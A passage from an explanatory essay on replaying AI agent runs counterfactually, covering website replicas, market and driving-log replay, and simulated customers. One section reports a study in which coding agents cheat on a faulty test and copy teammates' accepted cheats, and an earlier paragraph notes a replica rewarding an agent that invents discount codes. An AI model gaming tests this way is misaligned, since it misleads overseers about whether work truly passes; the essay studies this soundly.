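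After a reset, the software checks that the database matches the seed file byte for byte. The seeding code runs again whenever the site starts, and saving even an empty change can alter the database file's internal bookkeeping. Each seeding function therefore has to stop before it writes anything if its data already exists. The builders also set the current date to a fixed value where a task depends on words such as "tomorrow". A reset takes 6.7 seconds on average.

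If the shop's engineers give each of 20 branches its own replica of the supplier's website, every branch finds all 12 grinders in stock, which removes the interference that spoiled the live experiment. The experimenter can also see the database, which only the supplier can do on the live site. WebHarbor's checking programs compare the database's contents before and after a run, so they can fail an agent that made the right purchase but also changed a delivery address.

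A reset returns the site to the beginning of a task, whereas a counterfactual branch usually starts partway through. To reach that point, engineers can repeat the earlier actions or save a checkpoint of both the site and the browser. Saving the site alone may not be enough. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates websites that keep the contents of a shopping cart in the browser's own storage, so a copy of the site's files would restore an empty cart. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that search results on WebArena's map could depend on which part of the map was visible. The same search might therefore return different results in a branch restored with a different view.

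Even after a perfect reset, the agent's own model can behave differently from run to run. For this reason, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which describes ten replicas with fixed seeds, claims identical site behavior only if the agent takes identical actions.

### Pages that no task needed

Nobody can rebuild all of Amazon, so WebHarbor limits each replica to the pages, data and functions that its tasks need, plus enough surrounding content to make the site realistic. This works well for an agent doing those tasks, but a counterfactual branch may need pages, data or functions that the replica leaves out.

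Suppose the shop's engineers build a replica of the supplier's website from the original run, in which the agent searched for a grinder, put 12 in the cart and paid. The manager wants to know whether the agent should have asked for a bulk discount first. On the live site, a contact form would have sent the question to a salesperson. On the replica, one of two things is likely to happen:

- There is no contact page. The agent gets an error, gives up on the discount and places the order anyway, a few steps later than in the original run.
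- The form exists, but nothing is connected to it. The agent sees "Message sent" and waits for a reply that never comes.

In both cases asking looks useless, whatever the salesperson would have said. The replica can also reward behavior that would fail in reality, as the stateless mock did when it sold one grinder twice. If the checkout page accepts any discount code, for example, an agent that invents one gets a lower price, and guessing looks like a good strategy.

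The factual branch has an advantage because it follows the path that the builders tested most carefully. The measured difference between the two branches therefore combines the effects of changing the action and leaving that path, and running more branches doesn't separate these effects.

A page missing from the replica leaves an error in the log, so the experimenter can count the branch as unfinished, as with a request that matches no recording. A button that does nothing is harder to detect because the page may look normal.

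### Coverage weighted by visits

In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a real app their replicas preserve. They built 34 Android apps from screenshots and recordings of people's phone use, starting with the pages that appeared most often. For four of the apps, they compared the replicas with 963 recorded runs of the originals, which contained 6,442 page visits. They gave each type of page a level from 0 to 3.

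| Level | What the replica has | Share of visits to pages at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No such page | 100% |
| 1 | Something that looks like the page, but that the agent can't reach or use as in the real app | 97.7% |
| 2 | A page the agent can reach and use, with important content or actions missing | 92.4% |
| 3 | A page whose main action works and has the expected effect | 73.0% |

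Write n(p) for the number of recorded visits to page type p, and ℓ(p) for its level. The coverage at level k is

coverage(k) = Σₚ n(p) · 1[ℓ(p) ≥ k] / Σₚ n(p)

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. So 73.0% means that nearly three quarters of the visits in ordinary use went to pages whose main action works in the replica. In one of the four apps, the figure was only 51.0%.

These percentages are useful for predicting how an agent will fare if it uses an app as people usually do, but much less useful for an unusual branch. Suppose an app has ten types of page and 1,000 recorded visits. Three types receive 900 of the visits and work perfectly, while the other seven don't work at all. The coverage at level 3 is 90%, although 70% of the page types are broken. A page that nobody opened in the recordings has n(p) = 0, so leaving it out of the replica doesn't affect the score.

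The links between pages show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues counted how often people went directly from one page to another and checked whether the replica allowed it. The replicas preserved 73.7% of the transitions that occurred at least ten times and 59.7% of those that occurred at least twice, weighted by use. The second group includes the first, so the replicas must have preserved less than 59.7% of the transitions that occurred two to nine times.

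For a counterfactual question, it makes sense to measure the replica's coverage over the pages that the counterfactual branches visit or try to visit. An experimenter can do this after the runs by checking the level of each of those pages. If the factual branches used only level 3 pages but half of the counterfactual branches depended on a level 2 page, the comparison would be suspect even if the replica's overall coverage were excellent.

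### A website with only one visitor

A replica lacks some features of the live website even if every page works. Bot detection is the most obvious, since avoiding it is one reason to build a replica. Suppose the agent in one branch opens 60 product pages to compare grinders, and the agent in another buys the first suitable grinder it finds. The supplier's live site might block the first agent halfway through, but on the replica that agent finishes its comparison and gets the better price.

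Like a scripted mock, the replica also has no other customers, so the agent can put a grinder in the cart, spend an hour comparing alternatives and still find it available. Prices stay as they were in the seed file, so the agent never sees a sale or a price increase, however long it waits. *WebHarbor* states that its replicas approximate features such as live price tickers or replace them with fixed content.

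Real purchases often depend on organizations other than the shop. The buyer's bank may ask for confirmation in its own app, or the site may send a code by text message. A replica that accepts the card immediately makes buying look easier than it is. An agent with no access to the buyer's phone could then get a false clearance, passing every test in the replica but failing at its first real checkout.

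Some differences make the replica harder than the real site. WebHarbor adds at least five products to each task, each of which fails exactly one of the buyer's requirements, such as the color or the price limit, so that the agent can't succeed by picking the only plausible result. If the real supplier sells only two grinders, checking every detail will look more valuable on such a replica than it would be in practice.

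### Defects, and disturbances added on purpose

The pages that builders do include can be faulty. WebHarbor's pilot study of 26 replicas written by coding agents found 13 with visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match the products, and 14 with broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. The coding agents often missed these problems but people noticed them easily, so each site in the final collection went through two or three rounds of human review, at one to two hours per round. The reviewers compared each replica with the original and carried out every task, so they were more likely to catch defects in the parts of the site that the tasks use than elsewhere.

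Old replicas also need maintenance. Miyai and colleagues report that WebArena's map has returned no search results since April 2025. They also reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed, and found that 134 had wrong or ambiguous instructions or answers, or faulty scoring. Those 134 tasks are about 20% of all WebArena tasks that don't use the map.

Yuan and colleagues object that self-hosted sites are too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or slow connections. Their system has one AI agent build a fictional website around a task and another add such disturbances. A third agent then tries to complete the task in a real browser by following the planned solution. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed this check. The check shows that a task is still possible, but not that the disturbances are as frequent or troublesome as on real websites.

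An experimenter can also add disturbances to an existing replica. Kara and colleagues place a proxy between the agent and the site that delays pages, returns server errors or holds back the scripts that make buttons work. Agents' success rates fell significantly on all three benchmarks they tried. The proxy can cause a failure at a chosen point, such as the third time the agent loads the checkout page. An experimenter replaying a run can therefore give both branches the same delays and failures, so that a difference between them doesn't come from one having a slower connection.

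Drift can become a controlled variable in the same way. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) has three websites in six versions each, with the same data and tasks but designs from different periods of the web. Agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to a change of design, as were text-based agents trained on a single version. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests procedures that agents have learned on one version of a site. The procedures became less reliable when the layout changed, and pop-ups that blocked the page reduced reliability the most. If offering the supplier a larger order helps on one frozen design and hurts on another, the manager should not expect the result to hold after the supplier's next redesign.

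### The same order with different gaps

The WebHarbor team compared four models on WebVoyager's live websites and on replicas of the same sites.

| Model | Live sites | Replicas | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

Every model did better on the replicas, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. *WebHarbor* treats this as strong evidence of consistency, since all six pairs of models kept their order and the rank correlation was 1.0. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would produce the same ranking once in 24 times. Matching rankings are also likely even if the replicas don't closely resemble the original websites, because a more capable model tends to do better on any website.

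The gaps between the models changed much more. Qwen3-VL-235B's lead over GPT-5.1 shrank from 10.5 points on the live sites to 1.7 on the replicas, while GPT-5.1's lead over Qwen3-VL-4B grew from 3.3 points to 11.9. If the replica test had about as many tasks as WebVoyager's 643, a 1.7-point lead could easily be due to chance, so the order of the top three models on the replicas is uncertain.

Outdated and blocked tasks explain part of the general increase in scores, but they don't easily explain why the gaps between models changed. If 22% of the live tasks were impossible for every model and the replicas were otherwise identical to the live sites, each model's replica score would be about 1.28 times its live score (1/0.78). Qwen3-VL-235B's lead over GPT-5.1 would then grow from 10.5 points to about 13.5. Instead, the lead almost disappeared. Either the obstacles on the live sites affected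 GPT-5.1 more than the other models, or the replicas were easier in ways that helped it more.

Blocking may also explain less than it seems to. The WebHarbor paper lists the same 52.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, as another team's result, in another comparison that leaves out trials stopped by CAPTCHAs. If this live score excludes blocked trials, blocking can't account for that model's increase.

The manager needs only the right ranking to choose between actions that cost the same, but also needs the right size of effect to decide whether an improvement is worth its extra cost. Suppose the success rates for Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.1 belonged to two ways of ordering from the supplier, and the better one had extra costs equal to the loss of five orders in every hundred. After those costs, it would be 5.5 orders per hundred ahead on the live site but would appear to be 3.3 behind on the replica. The manager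 would reject it, although the replica had ranked the two success rates correctly.

A ranking of models is also only indirect evidence about actions. Each model's score is an average over complete runs on many tasks, and most of those runs probably stayed on pages the builders had prepared. A replay compares two actions at one step, and one of them may lead to a page that doesn't work in the replica.

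In 2025, Miyai and colleagues made a similar comparison with older models. They used 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts, and 70 similar tasks on real websites. GPT-5 scored 48.3% on the replicas and 31.4% on the real sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The models again ranked in the same order on both, but three models would do so by chance one time in six. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the real sites was only five tasks out of 70. Because the two sets of tasks differed and many of the real sites blocked agents, the difference in scores doesn't show how much easier the replicas were.

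Even on a single replica, the measured gap between two models can depend on the scoring method. On WebHarbor's own test of 306 tasks, programs that checked the database and the final answer scored one small model 0.9 points higher than the model it was trained from. An AI judge that reviewed the same runs scored it 6.0 points higher.

### Training on replicas and testing on live sites

The best evidence for replicas comes from training. WebHarbor improved a model with about four billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The model practiced only on replicas, with 2,288 tasks from 123 sites. Another team had already trained the same starting model with the same method on 2,102 tasks from 704 live websites.

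| Test | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena, self-hosted | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The replica-trained model had never practiced on copies of WebVoyager's 15 websites, so it can't have succeeded there by memorizing them. Its training on the replicas evidently helped it on real sites. However, the result comes from one small model, and the other team measured the live-trained model's scores, so the live sites may have changed between the two sets of tests. WebHarbor's training tasks also included many more logins and transactions, so the advantage may come partly from better tasks.

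Liu and colleagues found that replicas worked best in combination with real apps. A model that did half its practice on their replicas and half on real apps completed 45.3% of 150 tasks on real phones, seven tasks more than a model that had practiced only on real apps (40.7%). In a separate experiment, a model that learned only from recorded runs on the replicas scored 46.6% on AndroidWorld, an established test with real apps, while one that learned only from runs on AndroidWorld's own apps scored 56.9%. A model that learned from a mixture of the two scored 71.6%.

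A replica that is good for training can still respond wrongly to a particular action. A model that practices on thousands of tasks can learn to use search boxes and forms even if some buttons do nothing, because the useful lessons outnumber the false ones. But a counterfactual branch may depend entirely on one of those buttons. The live tests contain few of the actions for which replay is most useful. Of the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks that were valid for all three agents, 128 only asked the agent to find information, and just one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks explicitly asks it to sign in. The model's success on these tests is good evidence that an agent can learn from replicas how to find a grinder and its price, but weak evidence that a replica's checkout responds to an order as the supplier's would.

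## People and other agents who respond

A replica of a supplier's website can respond to a new order because its checkout follows rules that engineers can copy. But when a counterfactual branch depends on how a customer with a broken coffee grinder would answer, engineers can't copy the customer to find out.

A customer may react to a single word in the agent's message, whereas a payment provider returns the same confirmation whether the agent was friendly or curt. The customer's reply also depends on facts that no log contains, such as whether the grinder they ordered was a present for Saturday. The owner of a service can restore its records to an earlier state, but a customer who has read one offer can't forget it before reading another.

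The customer's reply can be written as

r = g(h, a, z, u)

where h is the conversation so far, a is the agent's latest action, z is the customer's private state, including memories, and u is chance, such as a phone ringing at the wrong moment. The original run shows r for one value of a. To learn what this customer would have said to another offer, the shop needs the reply to a′ with h, z and u unchanged, and it can restore only h.

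### Three ways to supply the answer

Suppose the customer replied to the confirmation email with "Thanks, that was quick." In the counterfactual branch, the agent instead asks whether the customer would like a replacement. The shop can keep the recorded reply, have a language model write a new one, or ask a person the question.

| Source of the reply | What it assumes | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
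| The recording | The customer would have written the same words whatever the agent did | "Thanks, that was quick" now looks like a yes to the replacement |
| A simulated customer | The model accepts and refuses about as often as such customers would | The model politely accepts, but most real customers needed a grinder by the weekend |
| A person | The person is in the same position as the customer was | A paid participant accepts because waiting a week costs them nothing |

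If the shop asks a person, it has to decide whom. The original customer already has the $120 back, so the question is now hypothetical for them. Another customer with a broken grinder has a real stake in the answer but a different private state. A participant who plays the customer has neither the original customer's private state nor a broken grinder.

The shop also can't reset people between branches. Someone who has refused a replacement will not react to a refund as they would have without the earlier offer. The shop therefore needs different people for each branch and should assign them at random. Comparing the branches then estimates the average effect of the offer, not its effect on the customer who complained. If 60% of customers are satisfied after one action and 70% after the other, the shop needs about 350 people per branch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the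 usual 5% significance level.

### Editing one turn and keeping the user's words

Keeping the recorded replies is the cheapest option, and for some questions it is a deliberate choice. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied why language models do worse when a user reveals a task piece by piece than when the user states it all at once. They suspected the model's own earlier answers, which stay in the conversation and influence later ones. Their method, Turn Surgery, tests one answer at a time:

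1. Take a finished conversation U₁, A₁, …, U_T, A_T, where U is a user's message and A is the assistant's answer.
2. Replace one answer before the last with the word "Acknowledged."
3. Send the user's later messages exactly as recorded, and have the model write a new answer to each.
4. Score the final answer and compare it with the original score.

The researchers used 237 conversations in which one of five models had done worse than it did with the full task. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one replacement raised the score. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it.

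The 63.7% figure probably overstates how often an earlier answer caused the failure. All 237 conversations had gone badly, so a new attempt would sometimes go better by chance, and each conversation had about six attempts. If regenerating the later answers without any edit fixed a conversation 10% of the time, six independent attempts would fix 47% of conversations at least once.

Li and colleagues therefore added a control like the placebo in ReplayRCA, in which the model regenerated the later answers after the original, unedited turn. On 40 conversations with one model, the edited branches scored 0.085 higher than the controls on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.15, so the edits themselves helped on average. Single results were less reliable. They took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 edits had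 the same kind of effect all three times, even at temperature zero.

Even a perfectly repeatable result would cover only part of what the edit does. Write E(y | a, r) for the expected outcome when the agent takes action a and the user then sends the messages r. With r for the recorded messages and r′ for the ones the user would have sent after a′, the total effect splits into two parts:

E(y | a′, r′) − E(y | a, r) = [E(y | a′, r) − E(y | a, r)] + [E(y | a′, r′) − E(y | a′, r)]

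Turn Surgery measures the part in the first pair of brackets, where the user's messages stay fixed. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude the part in the second pair, which comes from the user's reaction. This is reasonable for their question because the whole task was fixed in advance and each message mostly revealed the next piece of it. Their "user" was also a language model, so they could have run it again, but changes in its messages would then have been mixed with the effect they wanted to isolate.

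The method can fail even on such tasks. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants a table or a list, and the user answers "the second". If the experimenter replaces the question with "Acknowledged.", the answer refers to nothing. The edit then looks harmful because the replay contains a reply that no user would have given to "Acknowledged." In the shop, the effect of offering a replacement depends almost entirely on whether the customer says yes, so keeping the customer's words fixed leaves out what the manager wants to know.

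### A market that doesn't react to the trade

Financial firms have dealt with this problem for much longer, because they usually test a trading strategy on historical data before risking money on it. A stock exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at stated prices. In market replay, software feeds historical orders into a simulated exchange at their original times, and the new strategy adds its own orders.

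Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, describe an order book in which the highest offer to buy is $585.33. The cheapest 200 shares for sale cost $585.94 each, the next 200 cost $585.98 and the 200 after that cost $586.10. A trader who buys 400 shares at once removes the two cheapest offers, which raises the midpoint between the highest buying and lowest selling prices by 8 cents. Real traders might respond by raising their own prices, but in market replay the recorded orders arrive unchanged.

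The researchers placed 100 large buy orders and 100 large sell orders, each in its own replay and each twice the size of the best available offer. The price jumped and then moved back towards its historical path, returning completely after the sell orders. They then built an artificial market of 100 simple trading programs, each with its own view of what the stock was worth. They ran 100 pairs of simulations, with the large order in one run of each pair and not in the other, using the same random numbers for both. In the artificial market, the price settled at a new level after the large order. The order changed how many shares the programs held and the prices they saw, so they placed different orders.

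Each pair has a factual and a counterfactual branch with the same chance events. The experimenters can run both only because every trader in this market is a program they can restart. Balch and colleagues point out that in a real market nobody can know what would have happened without the order. They don't claim that the artificial market is the more realistic of the two. Its lasting price change fits existing theories of large trades better, but its traders choose at random whether to buy or sell.

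Leaving out the reaction can change which action looks best. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, warn that a simulator without it "overstates profits and understates risk". Their own simulator draws each event at random from probabilities estimated on market data, and then adjusts them for recent trades. It computes

φ = Σₖ (1 + sₖ/50)^(−3/2) · εₖ · √Vₖ

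where sₖ is the number of seconds since trade k, Vₖ is the size of the trade, and εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. If φ is positive, the simulator multiplies the weight of a sale by e^(0.036φ), which pushes the price back down. A purchase of size 4 makes a sale about 7% more likely relative to other events immediately afterwards, and about 3% more likely after 50 seconds.

Noble and colleagues tested a strategy that buys when a signal predicts a rising price. When the simulated market did not react to the strategy's trades, raising the limit on the number of shares it could hold always increased profit, so a trader relying on that version would choose the largest position available. When the market did react, profit stopped growing beyond a certain limit and in some cases fell. The researchers set the strength of the reaction to match a theoretical curve, not measured reactions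 to their own trades, so the simulator's estimate of the best position is only as accurate as that theory.

Leaving out other traders' reactions matters less when the trade is small. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) replays a heavily traded futures market and lets a new algorithm trade as though its orders had no effect on the market. It describes this assumption as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of the trading volume and strained at 6.9%. A similar assumption is harder to justify for a conversation between a customer and an agent, because the agent writes about half of the messages.

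The original run can also provide some evidence about the missing reaction. *Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (2026) starts from the order queue observed after a large trade and simulates a range of queue histories that could have occurred without the trade, keeping only those consistent with the observation. An investigator can similarly give a model that simulates a customer everything the real customer wrote. But the market method relies on a mathematical model of how orders arrive, and nobody has a comparable model of an individual customer.

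### Cars that follow their recorded path

Developers of self-driving cars often test them in scenes rebuilt from real drives. In log replay, every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. If the test car slows down where the original car didn't, the vehicle behind keeps going and hits it.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts the results. They ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of test drives, with recorded traffic in one drive of each pair and traffic that reacts in the other. A collision counted as the test car's fault unless the car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

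| Driving program | At fault, recorded traffic | At fault, reactive traffic | Not at fault, recorded traffic | Not at fault, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Nearly all the collisions that were not the test car's fault disappeared once the other vehicles could brake. With recorded traffic, 98% of these were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the test car, so reckless braking doesn't explain them. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, but the increase could be due to chance.

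The four programs ranked in the same order by overall driving score in both kinds of traffic, although the study couldn't reliably separate programs with neighboring ranks. Choosing a program by its number of drives with a collision in recorded traffic would have been misleading. If no drive appears in both categories, VAD had the fewest such drives in recorded traffic (70, against 78 to 82 for the others) but the most in reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40).

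In the reactive version, each vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes according to a standard formula for following another car, and later returns to its recorded schedule. A simulated customer could similarly send the recorded messages until the agent writes something that calls for a different answer. That point would be harder to detect than a blocked road, because even a slight change in tone may change how a customer responds.

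Li and colleagues also replaced their reactive traffic with a few simulated cars that used only the braking formula. In about half of the drives, this changed whether a collision happened, compared with 5–6% when they repeated a drive unchanged. The test changed both the amount of traffic and its behavior, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The researchers also have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

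Simulated drivers that closely match recordings may still react badly to new situations. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tested models of other drivers on how closely they matched recorded drives and how they responded when the test car departed from the recording. The MTR model reproduced the recorded paths less accurately than the CTG model, but led to fewer collisions when the test car did something new. A simulated customer who writes just like the real customers in the shop's logs may likewise give the wrong answer to an offer that those customers never received.

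### Other AI agents, and who can restart them

The other party may be an AI agent instead of a person. An experimenter can restart such an agent if they control its model version, instructions and memory. Each branch then gets a copy that has never dealt with the shop. If another company hosts the model, the experimenter can usually replay the agent only in distribution.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used fresh copies to study how cheating spreads between agents. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. When working alone, 7% of the agents cheated.

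In several experiments, Vaid gave each new agent a file of its teammates' supposed work and changed one feature of the file at a time. When the file included a cheat labeled "accepted", 96% of the agents cheated. When Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate fell to 68%. The agents had no other contact with the supposed teammates, so the added line must have caused the drop.

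The most widely quoted results are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments with planted files. In teams of live agents, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These results are weaker because teammates work on the same problem, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads others to cheat too, so some of them might have cheated without seeing anyone else do it.

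The networks also show why restarting one agent may not be enough. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds as agents copied their neighbors. To find out what would have happened without the planted cheater, an experimenter has to restart all 256 agents, because changing one alters what the others see. For this comparison, a whole network counts as one observation. Vaid ran 12 networks, which is too few to establish a difference between two ways of linking the agents (34% and 26% cheating).

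Vaid also measured what agents carry over from earlier contact. When the agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, without seeing teammates' work, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clearing the conversation therefore removed most of the influence. If an experimenter restores the agent under study but leaves its partner's conversation running, the partner carries what happened in the previous branch into the next one.

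An agent that belongs to someone else can't be reset in this way. Suppose the supplier uses an AI sales agent, and the shop's purchasing agent asks it for a discount in one branch. The sales agent may save a note that this buyer haggles, and then be less generous in every later branch. Opening a new account for each branch avoids the note but also loses the shop's history as a loyal customer, which might have earned it the discount. The supplier may also switch to a newer model between two branches without telling anyone.

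The shop could build its own stand-in for the sales agent, but Vaid's results suggest that the stand-in's behavior would depend heavily on the model it runs. When one accepted cheat was in view, 96% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 86% of those running gpt-4.1 and 58% of those running gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. A scripted stand-in can also give misleading results. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 trials, but copied those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An experiment that used only the experimenters' cheats would have greatly underestimated how easily cheating spreads.

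### People in place of the simulated customer

Researchers have compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a written description of what the customer wants. The agent talks to this simulated customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow the company's policies. A program counts the task as a success if the final database is exactly right and the agent gave the customer all the required information.

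*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer, using the same tasks and the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators than with people.

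Differences in how people and simulated customers wrote may explain this. Of the people's messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3% of the people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give their details early and in full. In one task about returning an air purifier, a person typed a name and postcode, had to try again after a failed identity check and wasn't sure which order was the right one. That conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence.

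Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. After the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so the direction of the error depends on whether the investigator measures satisfaction or completion.

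Using real people doesn't settle what counts as a success either. Of the conversations that τ-bench's program scored as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Some may have accepted a solution that the program didn't recognize, and others may have missed a mistake. Participants were also paid to play a role, and the researchers excluded conversations in which an AI judge found that a participant hadn't played it properly. Some real customers answer only part of a question, so even this comparison may understate the difference.

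On 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make the simulator act more human by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100.

Specially trained simulators are not a simple solution, because a lower score for the assistant can mean either that the simulated customer is more realistic or only that it fails to follow its instructions. According to a survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulators trained on real conversations make assistants look considerably worse, exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. In the 31-model comparison, assistants also had lower success rates with the four specially trained simulators than with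 people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

### Too easy on average, too hard on some tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study across four countries, found errors in both directions. The researchers used only the shop tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o. They first changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulator alone therefore changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points.

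They had run every task five times with a simulated customer. To cover a range of difficulty, they then selected 18 tasks, three from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in these tasks. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and in only 39.0% on tasks where three of the five had succeeded.

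The error on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers chose them. A task that succeeds 20% of the time with a simulated customer will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the tasks with no successes were therefore just unlucky, and these would do better in any new set of runs, whether the customers were real or simulated. This selection effect explains much less of the gap on tasks with three successes out of five, because good and bad luck are more evenly balanced in the middle of the range. The finding that simulated customers make moderately difficult tasks too easy is therefore better supported.

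The two studies' results are more consistent than they seem. Because three tasks came from each of six equally spaced levels, the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, so simulation overestimated success here too, by about five points. Zhou and colleagues reported averages over all 165 tasks, which can hide underestimates on the hardest ones. They also used a more recent agent and included the airline tasks, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

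The gap also depends on who the people are. Seshadri and colleagues found a success rate of 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English, almost the same as the simulated average, and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. If the shop tests two wordings of an offer on a simulated customer, it may choose the one that works best for customers whose writing resembles the model's.

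Failures also had different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They judged the agent alone responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, and the customer alone responsible for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. An investigator who uses a simulated customer to find the step that made a conversation fail may therefore blame the agent too often, because the simulated customer makes fewer of the mistakes that people make.

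### Comparing two actions with a simulated customer

Like a mock that never fails, a simulated customer who always cooperates helps some actions more than others, so the error doesn't cancel in a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose one version of the shop's agent asks for the order number and another searches by name and postcode. The search succeeds 90% of the time. Asking for the number succeeds 90% of the time if the customer has it and 50% if not. If simulated customers always give the number in their first message, the two versions look equal. If half of the real customers can't find it, asking for the number succeeds only 70% of the time, 20 points less than the search.

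The nine-point difference between simulating models is a reason to use the same model in both branches, since otherwise a change of simulator could look like an effect of the action. A measured effect smaller than nine points can still be informative, because the simulator may shift both branches equally. The shop can check by repeating the whole comparison with several simulators. If the better action changes with the simulator, the result depends on how the customer is simulated. If it stays the same, the result is more robust, but all the simulators may be more polite than real customers.

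Errors in opposite directions can exaggerate a difference instead of hiding it. Suppose one action leaves the agent with a task like those that succeeded in three of five simulated runs, and the other leaves it with a task like those that never succeeded. The simulation shows an advantage of 60 percentage points for the first action. Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 39.0% and 30.8% on these two kinds of task for people in the United States, which would make the advantage about eight points. Some of the difference between 60 and eight is due to the selection of unlucky tasks, but a simulation can rank the actions correctly and still make the better one's advantage look many times too large.

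Changing the action can also change the simulated person. When the shop randomly assigns real customers to two offers, the groups have the same mix of incomes and temperaments on average, and the offer can't change who the customers are. A language model simulating a customer makes up any details the prompt doesn't specify, and it may make up different ones after different messages. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment with simulated people is therefore an observational study, in which the groups may have differed from the start. In one of its tests, an agent praised or criticized a book or film to a simulated user, and the researchers asked the user about traits such as income, education, religion and political views.

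The same check would work for the shop. If the agent offers a replacement with free express delivery, the model may simulate a customer in a hurry, and if the agent offers store credit, it may simulate a regular shopper. A difference in acceptance would then partly reflect two different customers. The engineers can write the important facts into the prompt for both branches, such as when the customer needs the grinder and how often they have bought from the shop. After each conversation, they can ask the simulated customer about other traits and compare the answers between branches. But the answers come from the same model, and asking about a trait may cause it to produce one that played no part in the decision.

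## Reconstructing an incident that could not be run again

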